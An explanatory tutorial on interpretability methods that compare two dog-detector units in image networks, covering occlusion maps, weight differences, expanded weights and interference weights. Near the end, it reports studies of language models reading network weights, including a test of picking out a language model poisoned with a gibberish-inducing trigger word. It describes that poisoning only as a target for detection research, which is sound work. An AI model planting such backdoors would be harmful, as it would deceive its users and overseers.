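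### Comparing the maps of units A and B

1. Choose photographs on which both units respond strongly, with dogs' heads of similar size facing the same way. Mark the midpoint between the eyes.
2. Find the position where each unit responds most on the original photograph, and measure that unit there throughout.
3. Slide the patch over the photograph $x$. For a patch centred on pixel $q$, record $D_A(q) = z_A(x) - z_A(x_q)$, where $x_q$ is the covered photograph and $z_A$ is the standardised pre-activation. Do the same for unit B.
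4. Shift the maps so that the midpoints between the eyes coincide, then average them for each unit.
5. Calculate the centre, width and shape of each average map, and resample the photographs to estimate the uncertainty in the differences.

Zhou and colleagues centred each map on the unit's own peak, which works well for comparing widths but removes information about where on the dog each unit's region lies. This procedure therefore aligns the maps on the dog's eyes.

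A positive $D$ means that the patch covered something that excited the unit. A negative $D$ means that covering the spot raised the response, so something there may suppress the unit. It's best to analyse the two separately. For the positive part, let $m(q)$ be the average map divided by its total, so that it sums to 1. Then the centre and the spread are

$$\mu = \sum_q m(q)\,q, \qquad S = \sum_q m(q)\,(q-\mu)(q-\mu)^{\top}$$

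The square roots of the eigenvalues of $S$ are the standard deviations along the map's longest and shortest axes, and their ratio measures how elongated the map is. In this invented example, the regions differ in size and location.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pixels below the eyes | 30 | 12 |
| Spread along the longest axis | 13 | 34 |
| Spread along the shortest axis | 11 | 26 |

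Unit A appears to depend on the snout and unit B on most of the head.

The standard deviation is sensitive to noise far from the centre. If 1% of unit A's map were 100 pixels from the centre along its longest axis, the standard deviation on that axis would increase from 13 to 16 pixels. The smallest square that contains 80% of the map is a more robust measure. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) uses the same percentage to measure how far attention reaches in image generators.

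Averaging can also make a map too wide. If unit A's map has a spread of 13 pixels on each photograph, but its centre varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 pixels, the spread of the average map is $\sqrt{13^2 + 15^2}$, or about 20 pixels. The maps for individual photographs show whether the unit uses a large region or a small region that moves. The difference matters for dogs, because the snout moves relative to the eyes as the head turns.

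### Small dogs or parts of dogs

A unit with a small effective field might respond to a small dog in the distance or to one part of a large dog. Resizing and shifting the same dog can separate the two explanations. You can start with a large cut-out of a dog and shrink it to several sizes, because enlarging a small one would blur its fur. You can then place each version on a plain background, measure each unit's strongest response, and record how far the peak is from the dog's centre. The numbers below are invented.

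| Dog's length | Response of A | Distance of A's peak from the centre | Response of B | Distance of B's peak from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 px | 2.3 | 0 px | 0.2 | no clear peak |
| 120 px | 1.1 | 0 px | 1.0 | 48 px |
| 240 px | 0.1 | no clear peak | 2.2 | 96 px |

Unit A responds most when the dog is 60 pixels long, and its peak stays at the centre of the dog. Unit B's peak is always 40% of the dog's length from the centre, towards the head. We would expect this if unit A responded to small whole dogs and unit B to heads of a particular size.

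Showing the parts separately would test this. If unit B responds to heads, it should respond about as strongly to the 240-pixel dog's head alone as to the whole dog. Unit A should respond less to the 60-pixel dog when either the head or the body is missing. If it responds just as strongly to the head alone, it detects small heads.

The shifting test keeps the grid position fixed and moves the dog under it. In a layer with a spacing of 16 pixels, moving the dog by 16 pixels shifts the activation map by one position. Smaller moves can change the activation values, because strided layers then sample different pixels. A canvas of about 500 pixels also helps, because a receptive field of 235 pixels near the middle doesn't reach the border. InceptionV1's convolutional layers can process images this large.

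Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, reported that units in different layers of VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers, detect dog faces at different scales. For each unit, they took up to 100 of the images that activated it most, cropped them to its theoretical receptive field, and averaged the crops, giving more weight to those that activated the unit more strongly. The average was blurred unless the crops showed the same pattern in the same place. The crops were 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide in layers one to five, and dog faces, human faces, cars and flowers appeared in several of the deeper layers.

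Rafegas and colleagues inferred the scales from the size of these crops, without resizing the dogs in the images. The crop size is the same for every unit in a layer, so it can't separate two dog-face units in the same layer. The units' average images might separate them, if the face fills one image and only part of the other. The 2014 occlusion study similarly reports nine units in a scene classifier, each tuned to people at a different scale or doing a different activity, but the researchers identified these units from the images that activated them most.

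Rafegas and colleagues also introduced a class selectivity index. If a unit's $N$ top images come from $M$ categories, the index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

Over half of the units in the last convolutional layer scored above 0.6, which corresponds to about 40 categories or fewer among 100 images. Because each breed is a category, a unit that responds equally to 40 breeds and to nothing else would score 0.61, while a unit for five breeds of spaniel would score 0.96. The index can therefore distinguish a general dog-face unit from a breed-specific one.

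A second index measures how much a unit's average image varies in colour rather than brightness. About 40% of units in the first layer were colour-selective, compared with around 20% in the deeper layers. So two dog-face units with equal receptive fields could still differ in the coat colours they respond to most strongly.

### Where the maps mislead

An occluding patch hides part of the dog but also adds its own edges and texture. A dark square on a pale face might resemble a nose and raise the detector's response. It helps to repeat the map with patches filled with random values, a blurred copy of the photograph and the average colour, because an effect that appears with only one kind of patch probably comes from the patch.

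The patch also widens the map. If a unit depends on a region $w$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide overlaps that region at $w + p - 1$ positions, so an 11-pixel patch makes a 40-pixel region look 50 pixels wide. A smaller patch gives a sharper map but may hide too little to affect the unit.

Covering one place at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either eye is enough to activate unit A, covering one eye changes nothing, so the eyes look unimportant on the map. Covering both at once would show that they matter.

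Max pooling passes on the largest value in a small window but not its position. In mixed4b, units in the 3×3 branch and the pooling branch both have theoretical receptive fields of 203 pixels. A 3×3 unit has a separate weight for each of the nine positions it reads, so it can be selective for an eye above a snout. A pooling unit receives only each channel's maximum over those positions, so the strongest eye response could move by two positions, or 32 pixels, without changing the unit's input. The layout of the weights shows this difference, but occlusion maps of upright dogs might look the same for both units.

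Gradients pass through max pooling only at the position with the largest value, so a gradient map for one photograph omits positions that would supply the maximum if that value fell.

Coarse grids also limit how precisely a map can locate something. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) compared the original InceptionV1, whose last grid is 7 by 7, with a version that ended on a 14 by 14 grid. The finer version misclassified more images (35.0% against 31.9%) but made fewer errors when it had to give both the class and the location (56.4% against 60.1%). The researchers attributed this improvement to the finer grid, but they had also added a convolutional layer and trained the network further, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

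### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. Attention then mixes information from the other patches into each patch's numbers, in proportions that depend on the image. If attention is unrestricted, every patch can affect every other from the first layer on, so the theoretical receptive field of every later unit is the whole image. Only measurements can then distinguish units A and B.

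A common measurement is mean attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws on, weighted by attention. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) summarises earlier results by Raghu and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on about 300 million images developed some attention heads (parallel attention calculations within a layer) with short distances in the lower layers. With too little training data, the heads in those layers kept attending over long distances.

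Measured fields are often much smaller than the whole image, but the studies describe them differently:

| Study | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *MFil-Mamba* (2026) | DeiT-S, a standard vision transformer | Whole image, strongest at the centre |
| *MFil-Mamba* | Swin-T, whose attention works within windows | Local |
| *VisionHOPE* | DeiT-S | Mostly near the centre |
| *RSRWKV* (2025) | A vision transformer for satellite and aerial images | High influence from only 0.08% of the image |

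Each of these papers introduces a competing architecture and uses the maps to show that its own model has a better receptive field. The choice of layer, image size and threshold can also change the result greatly. The maps describe whole layers, so they can't show whether two dog units in the same transformer have different receptive fields.

Attention in image generators is also mostly local. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* measured the smallest square around a position that contained 80% of the attention. In most layers, this square was less than 15 positions wide in one model and less than 20 in another. Limiting attention in Stable Diffusion to a neighbourhood 13 positions wide preserved image quality. A classifier might use distant patches more, since its task is different.

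The same occlusion procedure works for two dog units in a transformer, but aligning the maps to the dog matters more. Suppose unit A always depends on the dog's ear, wherever it is in the image. A map averaged around a fixed patch would spread over much of the image, even if unit A used only a few patches in each photograph. The average would have a narrow peak if the same maps were first aligned to the ear.

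Transformers also allow occlusion by leaving patches out, because attention can operate on any number of them. Leaving out the patches that show the ear removes it without putting a new pattern in its place. Training may not have included incomplete images, so leaving out the same number of background patches is a necessary control.

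## Comparing input weights and weight paths

Occlusion maps can show that units A and B depend on the same part of a dog, but not how each unit combines the features there. Two units in one layer often take input from the same earlier channels. When they do, any difference between their responses must come from their weights and constants, and subtracting one unit's weights from the other's shows which inputs cause the difference.

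### Subtracting the weights

Let $x$ list the activations of all input channels at all relative positions. The pre-activations of the two units at one position are $u_A = w_A \cdot x + b_A$ and $u_B = w_B \cdot x + b_B$, so

$$u_A - u_B = (w_A - w_B)\cdot x + (b_A - b_B)$$

An input with the same weight in both units cancels in the difference, however strongly it excites them. The weights must match at the same relative position, so an eye channel that excites unit A from one step up and unit B from one step to the left doesn't cancel.

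In this invented example, the units have equal constants, which we can set to zero.

| Input | Activation | Weight in A | Weight in B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Left-facing head | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.80 | −0.80 | 2.60 |
| Right-facing head | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.08 | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Total | | | | 2.32 | −0.02 | 2.34 |

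Fur supplies about a quarter of unit A's pre-activation, but it doesn't help to tell the two units apart because it contributes nothing to the difference between them. Someone who listed each unit's strongest inputs separately would still find fur on both lists.

The identity applies before ReLU. After ReLU, unit B is at 0 instead of −0.02, and a shared input can affect the difference between the units. Suppose the left-facing channel is at 0.1 and the right-facing channel is at 0.5. Without fur, the pre-activations are −0.11 for unit A and 0.41 for unit B, so the activations differ by 0.41. With fur at 1.0, the pre-activations are 0.49 and 1.01, so the activations differ by 0.52. The pre-activations differ by 0.52 in both cases, but fur raises unit A's above zero.

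### Putting both units on one scale

As mentioned earlier, a unit's scale is arbitrary. The reason is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(cu) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ for any positive number $c$. If a later unit reads this one with weight $v$, then

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b)$$

The two sides are equal for every $c$, so different weights represent the same function. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that analyse and edit weights, calls this a parameter symmetry.

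Suppose we double unit A's input weights in the example to (1.2, 1.8, −0.8) and halve the weights applied to its output. The difference in pre-activation rises to 4.66, and fur now appears to contribute 0.6 of it, although the network still computes the same function.

To remove the arbitrary scale, we can divide each unit's weights by $s$, the standard deviation of its pre-activation over the dog photographs. A unit's average pre-activation is $w \cdot \bar x + b$, where $\bar x$ is the average input, so the difference between the standardised pre-activations is

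$$z_A - z_B = \Big(\frac{w_A}{s_A} - \frac{w_B}{s_B}\Big)\cdot (x - \bar x)$$

The constants drop out, and doubling unit A's weights no longer matters because $s_A$ doubles too. The disagreement images and the optimised images were meant to make this same difference, $z_A - z_B$, large, so the formula can split the difference on any of those images into contributions from particular inputs.

Equal raw weights may no longer cancel. If $s_A$ were 2.0 and $s_B$ were 1.5, the fur weights would become 0.3 and 0.4, so fur would count slightly more towards unit B. This difference in how much of each unit's variation comes from fur is real, but it depends on the choice of photographs.

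### Ranking the inputs

The earlier channels have arbitrary scales too. If the left-facing head channel produced numbers half as large, its weights would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. A large weight difference may therefore come from a channel whose activations are usually close to zero. Multiplying the difference by the channel's typical activation removes this ambiguity. The weights in the invented table below are already on a common scale.

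| Input | Weight difference | Mean on dogs | Standard deviation on dogs | Size of difference × mean | Size of difference × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.91 |
| Fur | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Bicycle | −2.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The bicycle channel has the largest weight difference but is almost never active in dog photographs. The fur channel has a large average contribution, but most of it is the same for every dog. The last column is the better ranking for explaining why unit A exceeds unit B on some dogs and not others.

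The ranking is worth repeating on photographs without dogs, because the weights can also reveal channels that suppress the detector. If the bicycle channel averages 1.2 in street scenes, its contribution there is −3.0, larger in magnitude than any in the table.

Scoring inputs one at a time can still mislead when they occur together. Suppose an eye channel has a weight difference of 1 and a snout channel has −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.95. Each scores 0.7, but they nearly cancel on most photographs, and their combined contribution has a standard deviation of only 0.22. To account for such overlaps, let $\delta_i$ be the weight difference for input $i$ and $D = \sum_i \delta_i x_i$ the total. The share of the variance of $D$ that belongs to input $i$ is

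$$\frac{\delta_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

These shares add up to 1. A share can be negative if an input mostly offsets the others.

### Making thousands of weights readable

A ranking is only useful if we know what the inputs respond to, and in the middle of a network the inputs are channels identified only by number. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make the weights of InceptionV1 readable. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid, such as 5 by 5, which the paper shows as an image with different colours for excitation and inhibition.

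They label each grid with feature visualizations of the two units it connects, and compare this to naming the values in the registers when reverse-engineering a compiled program. The labels have the weaknesses of feature visualizations, so it helps to check which photographs activate an input channel before giving it a name such as "left-facing head".

A second kind of picture keeps the positions separate and combines the channels. At each relative position, the unit's weights on all input channels define a direction, or weighted combination of channels, and feature visualization can make an image of a direction just as it can of a single unit. For a car unit, the resulting grid of images shows windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. To compare units A and B, we could make each image from the difference between their weights at that position. The grid would then show what favours A over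 B, and where.

A single image can't represent a position where the unit responds to several unrelated things. A polysemantic unit for dogs and cars might respond to both snouts and wheels in its lower positions, and the images there could mix the two or show only one.

Factorisation reduces the number of grids. It approximates the weights of input channel $i$ at position $d$ as

$$w_{i,d} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{i,k}\, m_{k,d}$$

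where $K$ is small, $c_{i,k}$ is the amount of channel $i$ in factor $k$, and $m_{k,d}$ is the factor's weight at each position. Voss and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, which keeps the amounts $c_{i,k}$ from going below zero. With three factors, they can show a unit's weights as one small colour picture, with a factor each for red, green and blue.

Their best example is a family of six high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. Two factors, one for fine detail and one for smoothness, account for much of how all six work. The detectors differ in where these factors excite or inhibit them. Factorising the weights of units A and B together, with the same $c_{i,k}$ for both, could give an equally short description. For instance, both might use an eye factor and a snout factor, but with the eyes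 to the right of the snout in unit A and to the left in unit B.

Factorising the two units separately would give each its own factors, so their maps wouldn't be comparable. Voss and colleagues also point out that a factor can combine unrelated channels, and that the network applies its nonlinearity to units rather than factors, which complicates further analysis.

Some weight patterns are shared across a whole layer. For example, in networks that average over all positions before the classifier, the weights of the last few convolutional layers form horizontal bands. If units A and B are in one of those layers, similar bands in their weights are poor evidence that they do the same thing.

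### Expanded weights

Sometimes the inputs of units A and B are themselves too hard to interpret, or the two units have different inputs. In both cases, it helps to go further back. Suppose that hidden units compute $h_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_j U_{kj}\,x_j + b_k)$ and that unit A reads them with weights $v_k$. The expanded weight from $x_j$ to unit A is the sum over all paths of the product of the weights along each path:

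$$e_j = \sum_k v_k\,U_{kj}$$

In a convolutional network, the offsets along a path also add up, so the expanded weights across two layers with 3 by 3 kernels form a 5 by 5 grid. Voss and colleagues calculate expanded weights by making a copy of the network, removing its nonlinear operations or replacing them with the closest linear ones, and taking the gradient of a unit through that copy.

Expanded weights can reveal a simpler pattern than direct weights. For example, unit 208 in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 responds to black-and-white centres. Its strongest inputs are several units that distinguish black and white from colour, each with its own spatial arrangement. Its expanded weights from the layer before those units show that, together, these inputs make it respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

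Expanded weights are almost unavoidable in InceptionV1 because its 3×3 and 5×5 branches each begin with a 1×1 convolution, which reduces the number of channels to save computation in the larger convolution. In mixed4b, this bottleneck reduces 512 channels to 24 in the 5×5 branch and to 112 in the 3×3 branch. Bottleneck channels are often polysemantic because each one carries information from many others. Olah and colleagues therefore multiply the two convolutions together in their weight pictures, ignoring the ReLU between them.

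Expanded weights also let us compare units in different branches. If unit A is in the 5×5 branch and unit B is in the 3×3 branch, their direct inputs are different bottleneck channels, so $w_A - w_B$ is undefined. Their expanded weights, however, both start from the 512 channels of mixed4a. We can pad unit B's 3×3 grids to 5×5 with a border of zeros and subtract as before. For a unit in the pooling branch, we would need to replace max pooling with a linear substitute, such as averaging, so the positions in its expanded weights would be less reliable.

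The identity from the start of the section is exact for direct weights but only approximate for expanded ones. On a real image, a path contributes only if its hidden unit is active. With $g_k = 1$ for an active hidden unit and $g_k = 0$ for an inactive one, the effect of a small change in $x_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k v_k\,g_k\,U_{kj}$$

The expanded weight equals this effect when all the hidden units on the paths are active, which is rare.

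### When opposite paths cancel

The simplest failure is the function

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

Two paths lead from $x$ to $y$. One has weights 1 and 1, and the other has weights −1 and 1, so the expanded weight is $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times 1 = 0$. But $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, so it would be wrong to conclude from the zero that $x$ has no effect.

Boundary detectors in InceptionV1 have this structure. Unit 345 in mixed3b responds to a transition from fine detail to smoothness in either direction, because it combines high-low frequency detectors that face opposite ways. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the amounts of fine detail on the two sides, the formula above applies with $x = f_1 - f_2$. Fine detail on one side excites one of the high-low frequency detectors and inhibits the other, so the paths through them cancel. Voss and colleagues show that unit 89 in layer conv2d2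 strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed unit 345, but its influence on unit 345 nearly vanishes in the expanded weights.

Similar expanded weights therefore don't prove that units A and B have similar functions. If unit A responded to a boundary in either direction and unit B had no connection to fine detail, both could have expanded weights near zero.

One safeguard is to add up the positive and negative paths separately:

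$$P_j = \sum_k \max(0,\, v_k U_{kj}), \qquad N_j = \sum_k \min(0,\, v_k U_{kj})$$

With one hidden layer between the input and the unit, the real effect always lies between $N_j$ and $P_j$. The absolute-value function has $P = 1$ and $N = -1$, whereas an unconnected unit has zero for both. The range may be wider than the effects seen in practice, because some combinations of active hidden units never occur. Voss and colleagues similarly suggest finding the largest gradient that any input can produce between two units. Another option is to follow the paths that are active on individual images.

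### The circuit for left-facing and right-facing dog heads

Olah and colleagues describe a dog head circuit with mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. It combines features such as eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. At each step, a left-facing unit excites the next left-facing unit and inhibits the next right-facing one, and right-facing units do the reverse. In the fourth and last layer of the circuit, both pathways excite the same units.

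Mutual inhibition increases the contrast between the two directions. In an invented version of the circuit, let $L$ and $R$ be the left-facing and right-facing responses in one layer. The next layer computes

$$L' = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - 0.5R), \qquad R' = \mathrm{ReLU}(R - 0.5L)$$

The last unit adds the two responses from the third layer.

| Evidence in the image | First layer: $L$, $R$ | Second layer | Third layer | Last unit |
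|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly left | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.65, 0 | 0.65 |
| Both equally | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 |

With mostly left-facing evidence, the right-facing response fades out by the third layer. The last unit responds less to equal evidence for both directions than to either direction alone. Olah and colleagues say that the real circuit has some of the properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A unit that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would respond most when the image contained evidence for both directions.

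The positions of the weights also matter, and not only in the "head with neck" units. Where the pathways join, the positive weights from left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts of both kinds of head can converge on the same point.

Weights could therefore distinguish several ways in which two dog-head units might differ. The pair in the first example, with weights of (0.6, 0.9, −0.4) and (0.6, −0.4, 0.9), has the pattern of opposite pathways. If unit B instead had weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0.8), it would accept both directions. Unit A's weights minus unit B's would then be (0, 0.1, −1.2), with almost all of the difference in the weight for right-facing heads. The units would respond nearly equally to the left-facing dog, at 2.32 for unit A and 2.36 for unit B. On the mirrored photograph, unit B would stay at 2.36 and unit A would fall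 to −0.02. In the real circuit, a unit that accepts both directions is in a later layer than the directional units it takes input from, so comparing them would require expanded weights from a common earlier layer.

Subtraction exaggerates the difference between mirror images. If unit A's weights are those of unit B with the grids flipped and the left-facing and right-facing inputs swapped, the two units carry out the same computation for opposite directions. To check this, we can flip unit A's grids, swap its inputs, and correlate the resulting weights with unit B's. A high correlation would suggest that the units belong to one family. Olah and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in the curve detectors of mixed3b. Each detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of a similar orientation, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those of the opposite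 orientation. The whole arrangement rotates from one detector to the next.

Expanded weights are also misleading when units inhibit each other. In the invented circuit, ignoring ReLU gives a weight of 0.25 from the first layer's $L$ to the last unit, and the same from $R$. Yet on an image with only left-facing evidence, the real effect of $L$ is 1. On the "mostly left" image, raising $R$ from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the last unit from 0.65 to 0.55, although the expanded weight predicts a small increase. If the inhibition were as strong as the excitation, the expanded weights after one step would be zero, as for the absolute-value function.

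The evidence for the real circuit comes from reading its weights. Olah and colleagues note that eyes, snouts and other parts also reach the later head units along paths that bypass the two directional pathways. They don't report how much each route contributes to the response, and they left it to a later article to test their explanation by editing the weights. Removing the right-facing unit would be one such test.

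### The long tail of small weights

These explanations rely on the largest weights, but most weights are small. A unit in the 5×5 branch of mixed4b has 25 × 512 = 12,800 expanded weights from the layer before. Suppose ten of them are 1.0, the rest are 0.01, and every input is 1. If the small weights have random signs, their total will typically be about $0.01 \times \sqrt{12{,}790}$, or 1.1, which is roughly the same as one large weight. If they all had the same sign, their total would be 128, compared with 10 for the large weights.

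Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on its small weights, and suspect there may be something important in the small weights of polysemantic units. Olah and colleagues couldn't explain many of the smaller weights that feed curve detectors, but a replacement circuit whose weights they set by hand closely imitated the original detectors, which is somewhat reassuring. A dog-head unit has more complicated inputs, so the same may not be true of it.

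For units A and B, we can measure the effect of the tail directly:

1. Rank the inputs by weight difference times standard deviation on one half of the dog photographs.
2. On the other half, recompute $z_A - z_B$ from only the top 10 inputs, then the top 20, the top 50 and so on.
3. Record how much of the variance of the true difference each version explains.

An account based on 20 inputs is nearly complete for dog photographs if those inputs explain 90% of the variance, but at best partial if they explain 40%, even if all 20 have sensible labels.

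A weight's size doesn't reliably show whether it has a function, and an odd-looking weight may still have one. For example, some of InceptionV1's dog units carry information about cars, so a weight from a car channel to unit A isn't necessarily noise.

### Large weights that don't help

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found weights of this kind in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and its components pass information to one another through a shared list of only 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs to get 331 million virtual weights, which are closely related to expanded weights.

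The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Nothing in that text would justify the weight on its own. It exists because the model has 4,096 tokens and only 256 shared numbers, so training can't adjust every connection independently. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

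They measured each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average increase in the model's error when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to an output with predicted probability $p$, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,E\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

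A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or its output is already very improbable. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an example of the second case. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths make "utions" very improbable.

Weight size was a poor guide to helpfulness for "IN", but the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to sensible outputs and were helpful. A feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, and most of these weights were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved them down the list but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

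Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights across the whole model raised its loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. Pruning by weight size raised the loss far more. The remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, so even accurate filtering left too many to read.

InceptionV1 has a similar constraint. The expanded weights of the 5×5 branch in mixed4b connect 512 channels to 64 units through 24 bottleneck channels, so the 512 channels can't all have independent connections. A useful weight from a fur channel may therefore come with an unwanted weight from another channel with similar bottleneck weights. The study didn't include a vision network, and the proportions could be quite different in one, but the possibility of unwanted weights is a good reason not to base an explanation of unit A on one surprising expanded weight.

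The term $w^2 E[s^2]$ in the formula is the square of a weight times a typical activation, so it supports ranking inputs in that way. The remaining term, which depends on the output, has a counterpart in ReLU units. For input $i$ of unit A, we can calculate how much the activation would change if the input were removed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_A) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_A - w_i x_i)$$

Turner and colleagues use a similar calculation for weights that lead to features, because a gradient misses any input that has switched a feature off. In the first example, unit B has a pre-activation of −0.02, so its gradient is zero with respect to every input. Removing the left-facing head input would raise its activation from 0 to 0.78, while removing fur or the right-facing head would leave it at 0. Averaging the square of $\Delta_i$ over many photographs gives a ranking that includes inhibitors like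 this one.

Two large inputs can also cancel. In the language model, text position had little net effect on a feature that responds to line breaks, even though the feature's largest positive weights came from position. Position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions added up to nearly a constant. The same could happen in a dog unit with direct and indirect paths from the same fur channel. Ranking only its direct weights would then overstate the importance of fur.

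### Language models as readers of weights

Reading weights is slow, and in late 2026 several researchers tested whether language models could do it. The Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators published a blog post on 2 November claiming that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights what the network was trained to do. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved, told the newspaper that the ability probably came from training on people's earlier experiments.

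In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test over three days. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts, three for each of four game-playing networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

However, much of the information was in the first layer, where every weight belongs to a known square of the game board and a known kind of object. People can see the same information in a simple heatmap of weight sizes. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that weren't in the original test. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but wrongly inferred that the player collected a mole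 by stepping on it.

Both language models did much better with a network that Astra had written by choosing the weights directly. Each model was given the weights and the rules of the game, and could analyse the weights with Python but not run the network. Each translated the network into a program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were non-zero, and every unit it used had a designed function. A trained network has no such design and nearly all its weights are non-zero, so the long tail is again a likely obstacle.

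A test on image classifiers is closer to the problem of telling apart two dog detectors. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small convolutional networks with about 125,000 parameters, as plain text and without tools. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories are four vehicles and six animals, Claude identified the dataset and found a pattern of signs in the output weights that separates the vehicles from the animals.

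Ahmed then reordered the outputs of one of these networks, which moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 and left the network's accuracy unchanged. The model found the group in its new place but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including cars and trucks, which it called deer and horses. It had worked out the structure from the weights but apparently filled in the class names from memory. In another network, trained on satellite images and 99.57% accurate, the model found a green feature that favours one output and called that output "frog", although it was the output for trees.

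The model's reports suggest that it examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. In a network for cats and dogs, for example, it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence for a class was strongest in the top row of the image. It took this as a sign of heads and ears, but across all 78 units the second row had the strongest evidence. Most of Ahmed's conditions had a single run, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader. The study therefore shows what this model did without tools, and a model with Python might do better.

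Dog detectors are usually in those middle layers. Goworek and colleagues also tried a task that, like comparing units A and B, starts from a pair. They gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had poisoned so that a trigger word made it produce gibberish. Astra had no code to run. When the two models had been trained separately, it chose the poisoned one in all 10 attempts. When the poisoned model was a copy of the clean one with some extra training, it was right 7 times out of 10, which could be luck. It did not find the trigger in any of these attempts, even when it chose the right model.

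A language model could still save time on units A and B if it had Python, labels for the input channels and the ranked list of weight differences. One control, suggested by Ahmed's reordering, is to run the model once with the correct labels and once with "left-facing head" and "right-facing head" swapped throughout. If its explanation depends on the weights and labels it was given, its descriptions of the two units should also swap.

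## Tracing the causes of a response on particular images

Expanded weights don't reflect which units are active on a given photograph, but a path carries a signal only when the units along it are active. An ear channel may therefore affect unit A strongly on one photograph and not at all on another. To explain the response to a particular photograph, we need to find out which paths were active on it.

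### Paths that depend on the image

Suppose one layer of hidden units lies between an earlier layer and units A and B. Let $x$ list the activations of the earlier layer, $W_1$ the weights into the hidden units and $W_2$ the weights from the hidden units to A and B. As before, let $g(x)$ mark the active hidden units with 1 and the others with 0. The pre-activations of A and B are

$$u(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(g(x))\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

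The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(g(x))$ has $g(x)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has the same effect as ReLU on this image, because it keeps the positive sums and sets the others to zero. As long as no hidden unit switches on or off, a change in $x$ affects $u$ through the matrix

$$W(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(g(x))\,W_1$$

The expanded weights are $W_2 W_1$, which treats every hidden unit as active on every image.

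In this invented example, unit A takes input from a hidden unit for heads, and unit B takes input from one for bodies. A fur channel excites both hidden units. All four connections have a weight of 1. The head unit is above zero only if the photograph shows eyes, and the body unit only if the photograph shows a tail.

| | Head unit active | Body unit active | Effect of fur on A | Effect of fur on B |
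|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded weights | assumed | assumed | 1 | 1 |
| Close-up of a face | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Dog seen from behind | no | yes | 0 | 1 |

The expanded weights suggest that fur always affects both units equally, but on each of these photographs it affects only one of them.

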